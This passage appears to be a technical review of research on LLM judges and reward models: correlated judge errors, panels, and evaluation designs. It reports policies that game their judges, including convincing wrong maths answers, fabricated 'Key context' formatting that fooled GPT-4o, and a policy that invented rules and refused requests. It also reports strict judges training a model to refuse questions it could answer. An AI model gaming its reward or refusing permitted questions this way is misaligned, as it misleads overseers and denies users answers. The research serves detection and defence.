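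In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained T5 from scratch five times with different random seeds, then used human preference labels to fine-tune each of the five models into five reward models. The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out pairs, but their scores differed on the answers that best-of-n selected. Reward models that shared pretraining with the selecting model also tended to score its picks too highly, while those with different pretraining gave the picks significantly lower scores. Pretraining probably determines much of what a reward model can detect in a text, so reward models that share it tend to give undeserved credit to the same features.

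Ensembles of reward models worked better when the models were pretrained separately. On summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-n with such an ensemble beat the starting policy 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model. The evaluation judge was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it may have shared some of their errors. An LLM judge not trained on this data found more reward hacking in the policies trained with reinforcement learning.

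Even separately pretrained ensemble members made some of the same mistakes. Policies trained for helpfulness came to write about half of their answers as lists, although only 8% of the answers in the preference data had that format. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which reduced the opportunities for error. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that disagreement between members is a good indicator of uncertainty near the training data, but that far away from it they may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. A variance penalty can't help when all five scores are equally inflated, because their variance is zero.

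*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on how much averaging reward models can help. The result assumes that each reward model comes from an independent training run, and r̄ is the average score over all possible runs. As the ensemble grows, the quality of the best policy under a KL penalty approaches the quality obtained by training on r̄, and the expected difference shrinks like one over the square root of the number of members. If r̄ equals true quality, a large enough ensemble is nearly as good as a perfect judge. But a bias that every run shares is also in r̄, so adding members can't remove it.

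### How many independent votes a panel contains

LLM judges from different developers could make much less similar errors than judges that differ only in their random seed. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine judges from seven families. The judges had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from their most common label.

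A formula from survey statistics converts the correlation between judges' errors into a number of independent votes. For k judges whose errors have an average pairwise correlation of φ,

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2, independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to no more than 1 / 0.391, or 2.6. The majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single judge at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

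Choosing judges from different families helped very little. The average correlation between judges' errors was 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Weighting the judges by accuracy or using a statistical model of their errors closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting.

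Part of this correlation may come from the task. People often disagreed about these sentences, and the judges may have shared a reasonable minority reading. But the same nine judges were equivalent to only 2.0 independent votes on RewardBench, where each pair has a fixed right answer. Some correlation is normal, since hard questions are hard for everyone. By the same formula, ten human labels were equivalent to between 4 and 6 independent votes.

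A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt checked e-commerce labels. It was worth about 2.6 effective votes, yet it outperformed every individual judge. Family did matter there, with an average correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. Comparing Kohli's panel with its best judge also sets a high standard, because a developer needs labelled data to know which judge is best.

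Developers who send only disputed answers to a person will miss errors that all the judges share. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) changed a number or a name in true factual claims and showed them to small judges from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Among the false claims that GPT-4o could detect, all three judges accepted 16% of those with a wrong number, about three times the rate expected if their errors were independent. They all accepted 3% of those with a wrong name, 18 times the expected rate. Larger models from the same families did no better on scientific claims. They unanimously accepted 21 of 190 false ones, compared with 10 for the small models.

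When Zhou and Lin gave the small judges a trusted reference text, their unanimous errors disappeared on both the altered numbers and names and the scientific claims. But the judges did worse with a reference on claims that contradicted themselves. A majority of them accepted 14% of the false ones with a reference and only about 1% without.

### Wrong answers that spread from one judge to others

All these tests used fixed sets of items, whereas training shifts a policy's answers towards what the judge accepts. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied this with self-play, training Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts on its own answers. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 problems from GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school maths, and judged them without a reference answer. It then trained with DPO on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. After two rounds on different problems,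 the judge accepted 94% of the policy's answers to the 1,319 test problems, up from 72%, but accuracy stayed near 20%.

The difference between the pass rate and accuracy follows from three quantities. EM (exact match) is the share of answers that match the answer key. FPR is the false-positive rate, and FNR is the false-negative rate, the share of right answers that the judge rejects. The judge passes EM·(1 − FNR) right answers and (1 − EM)·FPR wrong ones, so subtracting EM gives

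gap = (1 − EM)·FPR − EM·FNR

Qwen3-8B, for example, had an EM of 0.331 after training, so 331 of every 1,000 answers were right and 669 were wrong. The judge accepted 93% of the wrong ones, or 622. Its pass rate of 95.1% implies that it rejected only about 2 of the right ones, so the gap between pass rate and EM was (622 − 2) / 1,000, or 0.62. Training barely changed the number of wrong answers, but it about doubled the share that the judge accepted, from 44% (about 300 per 1,000 answers) to 93%.

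Zhou had deliberately made the policy inaccurate by turning off its reasoning and asking for a short, structured answer. The gap can't exceed 1 − EM, so low accuracy leaves room for a large one. This limit holds by definition, since no pass rate can exceed 100%, though Zhou calls it a falsifiable prediction. When the policy could reason step by step, its accuracy was about 84% and the gap after training was only 0.09. The judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers in that test, so the low-accuracy setting exaggerates the gap more than it exaggerates the judge's weakness.

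Hard tasks can produce low accuracy without such a restriction. Qwen3-1.7B, with reasoning turned on, solved about 30% of a set of recent programming problems. When it also judged its own programs, choosing the best of 16 raised the gap from 0.20 to 0.59, while the share of selected programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

Zhou tested whether the maths answers exploited only the policy's own judge by showing them to judges not used in training. The table gives the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted in one of three runs.

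| Judge | Before self-play | After self-play |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, unanimous | 44% | 55% |

Averaged over the three runs, the unanimous panel accepted 65% of wrong answers after self-play. In the run shown, it accepted about 64% of right answers and 55% of wrong ones, so its approval was only weak evidence that an answer was correct. These wrong answers fooled judges that the policy had never trained against, as did the answers that deceived GPT-4.1 in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

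Using the unanimous panel as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%, without changing accuracy. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%.

Self-play doesn't always have this effect. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as policy and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 percentage points in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two. The effect was weaker with Llama-3.1-8B, which is a stricter judge of its own answers. The judge's reward still seems to be the cause, because the gap hardly changed when Zhou trained Qwen3-4B on the answer key instead of the judge's verdicts.

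### Why combining the verdicts doesn't solve the problem

Zhou argues that no monotone rule for combining such judges would protect against these answers. A rule is monotone if an extra vote to accept can never make the panel reject, which is true of unanimity, majority voting and weighted votes with positive weights. The argument assumes that wrong answers differ in how plausible they look, that every judge is more likely to accept a more plausible one, and that the judges decide independently once an answer's plausibility is fixed.

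To prove this, we can draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each judge and have the judge accept an answer if its probability of accepting that answer is above the number. These probabilities rise as the answer becomes more plausible, so some rejections may turn into acceptances, but no acceptance turns into a rejection. The verdict of a monotone panel can then only change from reject to accept. For example, if three judges accept a wrong answer with probabilities of 50%, 60% and 70%, and accept a more plausible wrong answer with probabilities of 90%, 90% and 95%, the chance of unanimous acceptance rises from 21% to 77%, and the chance of a majority from 65% to 98%.

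The proof is sound, but the evidence for its assumptions is weaker. After self-play, the three judges' acceptances of wrong answers had correlations of 0.29 to 0.38 with each other. One shared signal could cause this, but so could several signals that the judges weigh differently. Correlations of this size are also compatible with errors that only one judge makes.

The panel became less reliable after self-play mainly because training raised each judge's own false-positive rate. Shared errors contributed less. If the three judges had made independent errors at their individual rates, all three would have accepted 47% of the wrong answers after self-play (0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92), compared with the 55% observed. Before self-play, the same calculation gives 24%, compared with 44% observed. Shared errors mattered more on the programming problems, where three judges accepted the same wrong programs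 2.4 times as often as independence predicts.

The theorem also leaves open whether training makes wrong answers more plausible, and in two of the Gemma runs training apparently didn't. The theorem doesn't imply that panels are useless either. A panel that requires unanimity never accepts more wrong answers than its strictest member, although in the table it accepted only slightly fewer than Llama did alone. A judge that catches errors differently, such as by running a program, breaks the assumption of a shared signal and could protect the whole panel. Zhou allows for this exception, so in practice it makes more sense to look for a judge that works differently than for one from another company.

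### Making the judge answer first

One such change is to make the judge solve the problem before it compares answers. Zhou first prompted the judge to work out the solution itself and reject the answer if unsure, but it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before any comparison, and counted the policy's answer as accepted only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could still see the policy's answer. This test had only about 90 wrong answers, so the judge accepted roughly one. But the rate was also about 1% on the full test set, where the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer.

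The method works because the judge can now accept a wrong answer only by reaching the same wrong answer itself. If it does so independently of what the policy wrote, then

FPR ≤ 1 − the judge's accuracy on the problems that the policy got wrong

Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems, which puts the limit at about 7%. The 71.9% under the earlier prompt is far above this, so the judge can't have been solving the problems independently of the policy's answer, whatever its instructions were.

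A judge that solves each problem itself also worked as a training reward. In three runs, it accepted none of the policy's roughly 380 wrong answers. This prevented reward hacking, but the policy's accuracy at maths stayed essentially flat.

The comparison may overstate the benefit of having the judge answer first. In the Gemma experiment, the ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens, while the judge that solved the problems had reasoning turned on and could write 2,048. Some of the improvement could come from the extra reasoning. Zhou had also turned off the policy's reasoning, which gave the judge an advantage it would lack in most training. If the policy and judge are equally capable, the judge can't solve most of the problems that the policy gets wrong.

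On the programming problems with best-of-16, having the judge answer first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, and a 14-billion-parameter judge ended at about the same level. For the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 0.59 to 0.64. The method also needs a final answer that can be matched, which essays and advice don't have.

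A judge that relies on its own answer can also reject correct answers. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge without access to the source text flagged 20% of correct answers as faulty when it saw only the answer, and 54% when it also saw the question. Seeing the question apparently led the judge to form its own belief about the answer and use that as a reference.

### Errors on single answers and on kinds of question

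False rejections affect training as well, and judges can share them. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied which of a judge's errors carry over to questions the policy never saw in training. In 814 GRPO runs, each using 750 training questions, they trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had the higher expected reward only if the judge was more likely than not to accept the answer.

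Judges' errors about single answers hardly carried over to new questions. On training questions, a judge accepted its own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points. Yue and Vance also built an artificial judge that rewarded an arbitrary but fixed 35% of wrong answers. After training, it accepted 83% to 85% of the policy's wrong answers to training questions, but only 35% to 36% on new ones, the same as chance. The policy had memorised which wrong answers the judge rewarded.

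A judge's correct knowledge didn't carry over much either. Yue and Vance compared the trained policies with the untrained policy using a simple rule, which was to draw 32 answers to each question and abstain on the questions where the answers agreed least. Policies trained with the answer key, or with the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge, did no better than this rule. Knowledge from these judges corrected only about one answer in a hundred on new questions.

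This seems to conflict with the self-play experiment, where the policy's wrong answers became more convincing on problems it hadn't trained on. One difference is that the maths answers included a short explanation, while these factual answers were only a few words long. Yue and Vance found that a judge's preferences about form do carry over to new questions. In all eight runs, a judge that rewarded long answers made the policy write longer answers to questions it hadn't seen. The self-play policy may likewise have learned a style of explanation that judges tend to accept. Zhou argues that the errors were in the arithmetic and not in the style, but also found that the accepted wrong answers had become shorter and were cleanly laid out, which are both features of style.

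### How a policy stopped naming the capitals of former states

A judge's doubts about a whole kind of question carried over strongly to the model trained with it. Before training, Llama could name the capitals of 187 of 270 former states, such as Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire, and of all 65 present-day states in the test. After training with Qwen3.5-9B as a strict judge, it answered "I don't know" for 98% of the former-state capitals it had known and about 1% of the present-day ones. None of these questions had appeared in training.

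When Yue and Vance prevented the policy from writing "I don't know", it gave the right capital in 94% of the cases it had refused, so it had not forgotten the answers. The judge rejected Rome as the capital of the Roman Republic even though it gave that answer a 96% chance of being correct, because at this setting it accepted only answers that it rated above 98%.

Only 17 of the 750 training questions asked about former states. Llama had answered 12 of them correctly before training, but the judge rejected 11 of those answers. A rejected answer earned 0 and "I don't know" earned 0.5, so training favoured abstaining on these questions. The policy then generalised abstaining to the whole category.

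To confirm that the 12 verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance copied another judge's rejections onto the training questions and changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers. Llama refused 31% of the former-state capitals it knew when none of the 12 were rejected, 85% when four were, and 97% when all were. They repeated the test with more lenient verdicts, which accepted as many answers as the answer key did, and refusals rose from 5% with none of the 12 rejected to 90% with all of them rejected. Each figure averages only two or three runs, and the 31% comes from one run at 9% and another at 54%. Still, in both tests, every run with all 12 rejected had more refusals than any run with none rejected.

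### Strict judges and panels of judges

Yue and Vance made the judges strict because, with the usual threshold of 50%, the Qwen judge accepted so many wrong answers that the policy never learned to abstain. On new questions, Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100, compared with 11 after training on the answer key. Raising the threshold reduces wrong answers, but also makes the judge reject right answers that it scores as likely yet below the threshold. The table shows the share of known former-state capitals that Llama refused to give after training with each judge at four levels of strictness.

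| Judge | Usual threshold | Accepts as many answers as the key | Accepts 50% of answers | Accepts 35% of answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0% | 42% | 88% | 98% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1% | 38% | 51% | 94% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0% | 3% | 25% | 91% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 12% | 7% | 65% | 89% |

Strictness alone accounts for part of the loss, and the judges' choice of which answers to reject accounts for the rest. When Yue and Vance instead used the answer key and rejected right answers at random, often enough that the policy abstained as much as it did with the strictest judges, Llama refused about half of the questions on capitals of former states. A developer would not notice the problem from accuracy or the overall abstention rate, because the policies trained with judges withheld about as many known answers in total as those trained with random rejections.

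The four judges come from four developers, but they mostly rejected the same right answers. On the dataset that contained the capitals, when one judge rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases. A majority vote therefore didn't help. Yue and Vance added a fifth judge and set the panel to accept 35% of answers. The panel rejected 10 of the 12 decisive answers from Llama and 11 of 12 from Qwen, and the two policies later refused to give 95% and 85%, respectively, of the former-state capitals they had been able to give.

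A less strict panel might do better, because the five judges together were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than any of them alone. A panel could therefore accept more right answers without accepting more wrong ones. At one less strict setting, it would have rejected two to four of the 12 decisive answers, while single judges that accepted a similar number of wrong answers rejected four to eight. Yue and Vance did not train a policy with this panel.

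The problem extended beyond former states. On new questions that asked which country something is in, policies trained with strict judges refused to answer 83% of the questions whose answers Llama had reliably known, compared with 42% for policies trained with random rejections and 3% for those trained with the answer key. All these tests used short factual answers and a KL penalty that kept the policies close to their starting point. In one attempt with a different task, which involved refusing requests, the judges' rejections did not concentrate on particular categories, so it is unclear how often the problem arises in longer, open-ended answers.

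### Rewarding the policy for agreeing with itself

Since a judge's knowledge of single answers barely carried over, Yue and Vance tried training without a judge or an answer key. They drew 32 answers to each training question from the untrained policy. If at least 20 agreed, training rewarded that answer. Otherwise, it rewarded only "I don't know".

Averaged over the two policies and three datasets, training with the vote did almost as well on new questions as training with the answer key, scoring 0.2 points lower on a 100-point scale, give or take about one point. Llama refused to name 11% of the former-state capitals it had known, and Qwen 9%, far fewer than with the strict judges. The vote depends only on how consistently the policy answers each question, so it doesn't add a judge's uncertainty about whole categories of questions.

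The method fails when a policy is consistent but wrong. On one dataset, Qwen's accuracy reached 50% only when 29 of the 32 answers agreed, so a threshold of 20 rewarded many wrong answers. The result was 3.4 points lower than with the answer key, and raising the threshold to 27 removed the difference. Choosing the threshold therefore requires a sample of questions with known answers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still scored 2.0 points higher than the policy's own vote on average, and a Qwen judge that could see the reference answers scored 3.1 points higher. The policies trained with these two judges continued to name the capitals of former states.

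## Evaluating a trained policy with the same judge or a different one

Developers usually test a trained policy on questions it never saw in training, which shows whether it has merely memorised its training questions. If the same judge grades the test, the results don't show whether the policy has learned to exploit that judge, because the exploit works on the new questions too. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes such a case, found by accident in a set of 16 training runs.

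In one of those runs, Su trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on questions from HotpotQA, a dataset of factual questions, and GPT-4o graded the answers. GPT-4o also graded a test made from SimpleQA, another set of factual questions, which were not used in training. For about 400 steps, GPT-4o marked around 5% of the test answers correct. Within a few hundred more steps, that share jumped to about 95%. Nothing similar happened in the other 15 runs.

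Su then checked whether each answer contained the reference answer or its main words. On a fixed sample of 150 test questions at the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the answers correct, but only 6.7% of all the answers contained the reference. Of the 47 answers that GPT-4o accepted, 40 did not contain it. Before training, 8.0% of the model's answers had contained the reference, so the policy had not improved at the task. The post's summary mistakenly gives the 6.7% as a share of the accepted answers, and it doesn't explain why 31.3% is so far below the 95% on the training curve.

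The policy had learned a format with headers, bullet points and invented "Key context" sections. GPT-4o marked these answers correct even though it had the reference answers. Random variation doesn't explain this, since five repeat gradings of the same answers gave scores between 32% and 34%. Su also asked GPT-4o to add structure to the untrained model's answers without changing their content, and the share marked correct rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. This suggests that formatting alone can sway the judge, though the rewriting may also have corrected a few answers, and Su doesn't report checking for that.

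The held-out questions did not reveal the problem because the same judge was used for training and evaluation, and the policy could add a "Key context" section to its answer to any question. Su has since switched to a five-line grading prompt and has seen no reward hacking in many further runs. But Su still uses the same judge for both training and evaluation, so its scores alone can't show that the problem is gone.

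### Comparing changes instead of scores

A better test adds a second judge that took no part in training, and compares how much each judge's score changes:

1. Before training, choose the test prompts, the second judge and its instructions.
2. Sample answers to those prompts from the starting policy and from the trained policy, with the same settings, and save them.
3. Have both judges score all the saved answers, without telling them which policy wrote which.
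4. For each judge, subtract the starting policy's average score from the trained policy's.
5. Compare the two changes.

Here is a constructed example on a scale from 1 to 10.

| | Starting policy | Trained policy | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training judge | 6.0 | 8.5 | +2.5 |
| Second judge | 5.0 | 5.2 | +0.2 |
| Difference between judges | 1.0 | 3.3 | +2.3 |

Of the 3.3-point difference between the two judges' scores for the trained policy, 1.0 point was there before training because the second judge is stricter. Someone who scored only the trained policy might attribute the whole difference to training. Subtracting each judge's score before training from its score afterwards removes any bias that adds the same amount to both. That includes a preference for the policy's model family, as long as training doesn't strengthen it. The gain is 2.5 points with the first judge and 0.2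 with the second, or only 8% as large.

The other 92% could have causes other than reward hacking. The second judge may use less of the scale. If the starting policy's answers have a standard deviation of 1.25 with the training judge and 0.5 with the second judge, the gains are 2.0 and 0.4 standard deviations, and the confirmed share rises to 20%. The second judge may also be too weak to detect real improvements. One test is to have it score answers from a model known to be much better at the task. If those answers don't score clearly above 5.0 either, the gain of 0.2 is weak evidence of reward hacking.

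The number of prompts also matters. With 200 prompts and a standard deviation of 1.5 in the change per prompt, the second judge's gain has a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.4. This rules out a gain near 2.5 but can't distinguish a small improvement from none.

The developer also has to avoid using the second judge to make decisions during training. Suppose they use it, with the same 200 prompts, to pick the best of 20 equally good checkpoints. Chance alone would make the winner look 0.1 to 0.2 points better than it is, which could account for the whole gain in the example. Choosing checkpoints this way requires fresh prompts for the final test, and preferably a third judge.

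With their smallest judges, Liu and colleagues found a more extreme form of the pattern in the example. Policies trained on the non-reasoning judge improved faster on the training judge's score than those trained on the reasoning judge, but their scores from the gold judge fell further. A developer with only the training judge would have preferred the runs with the larger drop in gold-judge score.

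### When both judges are fooled

Suppose that the second judge's score in the example rises from 5.0 to 7.3. The policy may have improved, or both judges may reward the same fault, and the scores would be the same either way. Subtracting the score before training from the score after it removes a constant bias, but not a shared bias that training exploits. If both judges add a point for bulleted lists, and the share of answers with lists rises from 10% to 90%, both averages rise by 0.8 points even if the answers are no better.

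Disagreement between two judges about a gain is good evidence of a problem, but agreement is weaker evidence that the gain is real, especially if nobody has read the answers. The policy that Liu and colleagues trained to invent rules and refuse requests also scored highly with GPT-4.1, and only a hidden answer key revealed that Zhou's self-trained policy was no more accurate than before.

| Evaluation | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
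| --- | --- | --- |
| Training judge | Whether the score also rises on new prompts | Exploits of that judge |
| Related judge | Exploits that work only on the training judge | Errors and preferences shared within the family |
| Unrelated judge | Exploits that work only within one family | Errors that most judges share |
| Answer key or executed tests | Wrong answers that look convincing | Anything the key or tests don't cover |
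| Human raters | Faults that people notice | Faults that people overlook or can't check |

To rule out shared errors, a developer needs a measure that doesn't depend on how convincing an answer looks. Su's check for the reference answer was crude. It can miss a correct answer in different words and accept a wrong one that mentions the reference. But headers and bullet points don't affect it, so it exposed what GPT-4o had missed. For code, a developer can run tests instead.

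Essays and advice have no answer key, so someone has to read them. A simple method is to show raters answers from the starting policy and the trained policy side by side, in random order and without labels. If raters prefer the trained policy in 60 of 100 independent comparisons, the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%, which barely excludes the 50% expected by chance. With 400 comparisons and the same 60% preference, it runs from about 55% to 65%. Raters can also be misled by confident or flattering answers, so they need time and sources to check factual claims.

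### Optimised prompts and policies with a new judge

Several studies have tested whether gains from optimisation remain when a different judge does the scoring, though not all of them compared scores before and after optimisation. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that finds good prompts by having a judge compare their outputs. Llama-3.3-70B wrote the candidate prompts, compared the outputs and gave the final scores on a set of open-ended questions. Wu and colleagues were concerned that using the same model throughout might favour their method, so they saved the outputs of ten prompts from their method and ten from a rival, and had four other models score them from 1 to 5.

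Wu and colleagues' method beat the rival method with every judge, by 0.18 points with Llama and by between 0.09 (Claude 4.5 Sonnet) and 0.20 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) with the others. However, the rival method also relies on an LLM judge, and any overrating common to both methods cancels out of the lead. The test therefore supports the claim that one method is better than the other, but it doesn't show how much either improved on an ordinary prompt. Wu and colleagues also asked ten people to compare 20 pairs of outputs that Llama had scored differently, and on average 87% of them agreed with Llama about which was better. Their best evidence comes from 16 multiple-choice tasks, where the final score depends on an answer key instead of a judge. On 13 of them, their prompts were more accurate than those of the other methods that also use no labelled data.

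*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compares scores before and after optimising an agent's prompts. The agent searches a collection of documents and writes reports with citations. An optimiser rewrote its prompts to raise a reward based on whether the answer was right, the links worked and the sources supported the claims. The agent, the optimiser and the judges were all OpenAI models. Claude Opus 4.8 then rescored 12 test tasks. On those tasks, the gain was 0.129 with Claude as the judge and 0.069 with the original judges.

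The larger gain with Claude doesn't mean that the original judges underestimated the improvement, because an average over 12 tasks is uncertain by about 0.18 in either direction. This estimate is based on the full test of 500 tasks, where the change in reward had a standard deviation of about 0.32 across tasks. The result suggests only that the gain doesn't depend entirely on OpenAI judges.

Changing the questions made a larger difference in that study than changing the judge. The reward rose by 0.202 on the 24 tasks used to select the best prompt, but by only 0.079 on the 500 test tasks, which covered other topics. Lumer and colleagues attribute the smaller gain mainly to choosing among seven candidate prompts with a noisy judge and few tasks. In contrast, the apparent gain of Su's policy carried over to new questions but not to a check against the reference answers. A thorough evaluation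 therefore needs both new questions and a different judge.

*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) reports a similar check on policies whose weights had changed. The main evaluation used DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge. When GPT-4.1 was the judge instead, the paper's method still beat training with fixed rubrics and a 235-billion-parameter judge by 3.4 to 13.0 points on all four benchmarks. One benchmark was Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 gave high scores to Liu and colleagues' deceptive policy, so this check could miss that type of failure.

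### Training with a judge from another family

Cooper and Velásquez (2026), in *Narration-of-Thought*, changed the training judge as well as the evaluation judge. They wrote a prompt that makes a model list the people affected by a moral dilemma and the uncertainties involved before it gives advice, then used an optimiser to improve the prompt in two separate runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the answers in both runs. Haiku also judged them in one run, and Grok 4.1 Fast judged them in the other. The reward depended on how many affected people and uncertainties the judge counted, up to a limit.

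Both models then counted the affected parties in new answers by Haiku. The table gives the average per answer.

| Training judge for the prompt | Haiku's count | Grok's count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Haiku (same model) | 6.22 | 5.42 |
| Grok (different family) | 6.57 | 6.11 |

The prompt optimised with Grok did better with both judges, including Haiku, which had been used to optimise the other prompt. The difference between the two judges' counts also shrank from 0.80 to 0.46. Results were similar with answers from three other models, and the answers were shorter in every case. Cooper and Velásquez recommend choosing a training judge from a different family than the model that writes the answers.

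That recommendation is based on one run with each judge. The Grok run lasted seven rounds, compared with four for the Haiku run, and ended with a prompt that asks for at least six affected parties instead of five. This could explain much of the higher count, and another Haiku run might have produced the same instruction. Grok was also one of the two evaluation judges, as Cooper and Velásquez acknowledge. Naming more people doesn't necessarily make the advice better, and nobody rated the advice itself.

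In the same experiment, a constant bias cancelled out. On answers by Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku counted on average 0.51 more affected parties than Grok did, whichever prompt Sonnet received. Both judges therefore gave the same difference between the two prompts, 0.23.

### Changing the judge for untouched models

Other studies change the judge in a benchmark of existing models that the researchers did not train or optimise. These tests measure ordinary disagreement between judges, including any preference for a model family. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model notices needs that a user has implied but not stated. GPT-5.4 wrote the grading criteria and judged the answers. GPT-5.5, also an OpenAI model, came first, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 regrade seven models on a quarter of the dialogues. The table gives the overall scores of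 four of the seven, out of 100.

| Model | Judge: GPT-5.4 | Judge: Claude Opus 4.7 | Judge: Kimi K2.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.2 | 63.7 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 62.1 | 64.6 | 64.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.8 | 63.3 | 59.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54.3 | 56.8 | 62.7 |

Qwen3.5-397B replaced GPT-5.5 in first place under both new judges. GPT-5.5, Claude and Kimi each got their highest score from the judge in their own family, which is consistent with self-preference. But each score has a margin of error of six or seven points, and some of the leads are much smaller.

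GPT-5.5 remained first in one part of the benchmark, which tests whether a model offers something useful after the user says the task is finished. Its lead there was 25.5 points with GPT-5.4 as the judge, 8.2 with Claude and 5.0 with Kimi. Harfi and colleagues treat the smaller leads as the more cautious estimates. GPT-5.4 is the only judge they compared with human raters, and it matched the raters' majority verdict on 29 of 45 answers. Without the same comparison for Claude and Kimi, it isn't clear which judge gives the most accurate lead.

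Changing the judge made almost no difference in *VoxMem* (Sethu, Holden and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests how well 15 audio models remember earlier conversations. Gemini 3.7 Flash judged whether each short answer matched a reference, and GPT-5.6 Luna then regraded all 11,978 answers to the version with the shortest conversations. The two judges agreed on 98% of these answers, and the ranking did not change. Gemini 3.7 Flash favoured models from its own family by 0.88 points relative to GPT-5.6 Luna. This bias is small, but the top three models, two of them Gemini models, were within 0.9 points of each other, so Sethu and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from their order.

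The results most likely differ because matching a short answer to a reference leaves much less room for opinion than grading a helpful suggestion. But having a reference doesn't make a judge safe to train on. Su's judge had one too, and it made few obvious mistakes before training. The answers in a benchmark of untouched models haven't been optimised to exploit the benchmark's judge, so high agreement on them is weak evidence of what would happen if someone trained a policy with that judge.

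### Judges that become part of the system

Even a judge that is independent at first can lose its independence once developers build it into their systems. Dietz's *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* makes this argument about search systems. Researchers first show that an LLM judge agrees with people about existing systems. Developers then use the judge, or something much like it, inside their own systems, for example to rerank search results or filter training data. These systems then share the judge's preferences, so their leaderboard scores partly measure how closely they imitate it. As scores rise, more developers adopt the practice.

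Dietz doesn't object to using LLM judges inside search systems. Human assessors have confirmed that reranking search results with a judge produces real improvements. But if the same judge also evaluates the system, the score becomes unreliable. Dietz illustrates this with BM25, an old method that ranks documents by keywords. If we defined the relevant documents as the top 20 that BM25 returns, BM25 would get a perfect score without being a perfect search engine.

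Other researchers have raised the same concern. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) cites work by Clarke and Dietz in which UMBRELA, an LLM judge of search results, stopped being reliable under these circular conditions. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) presents small judges, each trained on human-labelled documents for one topic. It warns that using them inside a search system for any purpose amounts to training on the test set.

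According to Dietz, panels of judges, varied prompts and judges from other families don't solve the problem, because developers can train against anything that an evaluator can run. Only human judgement stays outside the training loop, so each round of evaluation needs fresh human judgements of the current systems. A policy can't have trained on judgements that haven't been made yet, but it can learn to satisfy past ones, whether they came from people or from a judge. Reward models are trained on human judgements, and the GPT-4o update that flattered its users had been rewarded for their thumbs-up ratings.

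This argument is strongest for public leaderboards, where everyone knows which judge is used and has a reason to optimise for its scores. A developer who tests one policy can keep a judge out of training, and the test remains useful as long as its results don't guide further training. Errors shared by the training and test judges are still a problem.

AI Evals FAQ's *Can I use the same model* (2025) gives more relaxed advice. It says that using the same model for a task and for judging the results is usually fine, because judging is a different task and what matters is how well the judge agrees with people. It recommends asking the judge narrow yes-or-no questions and measuring, on held-out examples labelled by people, the share of good answers the judge accepts and the share of bad answers it rejects. It suggests trying another model only if these rates are too low, since adding a new supplier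 can take considerable work.

This is reasonable advice for checking a product that nobody is training against the judge. It also fits Roytburg and colleagues' finding that much apparent self-preference is ordinary confusion. But a judge's agreement with people can change during training, as Su's figures show. Going by the check for the reference answer, 138 of the untrained model's 150 answers were wrong, and GPT-4o rejected 137 of them (99%). After training, 140 answers were wrong, and GPT-4o rejected only 100 of them (71%). A developer who tested the judge only on the untrained model's answers would have missed this drop.

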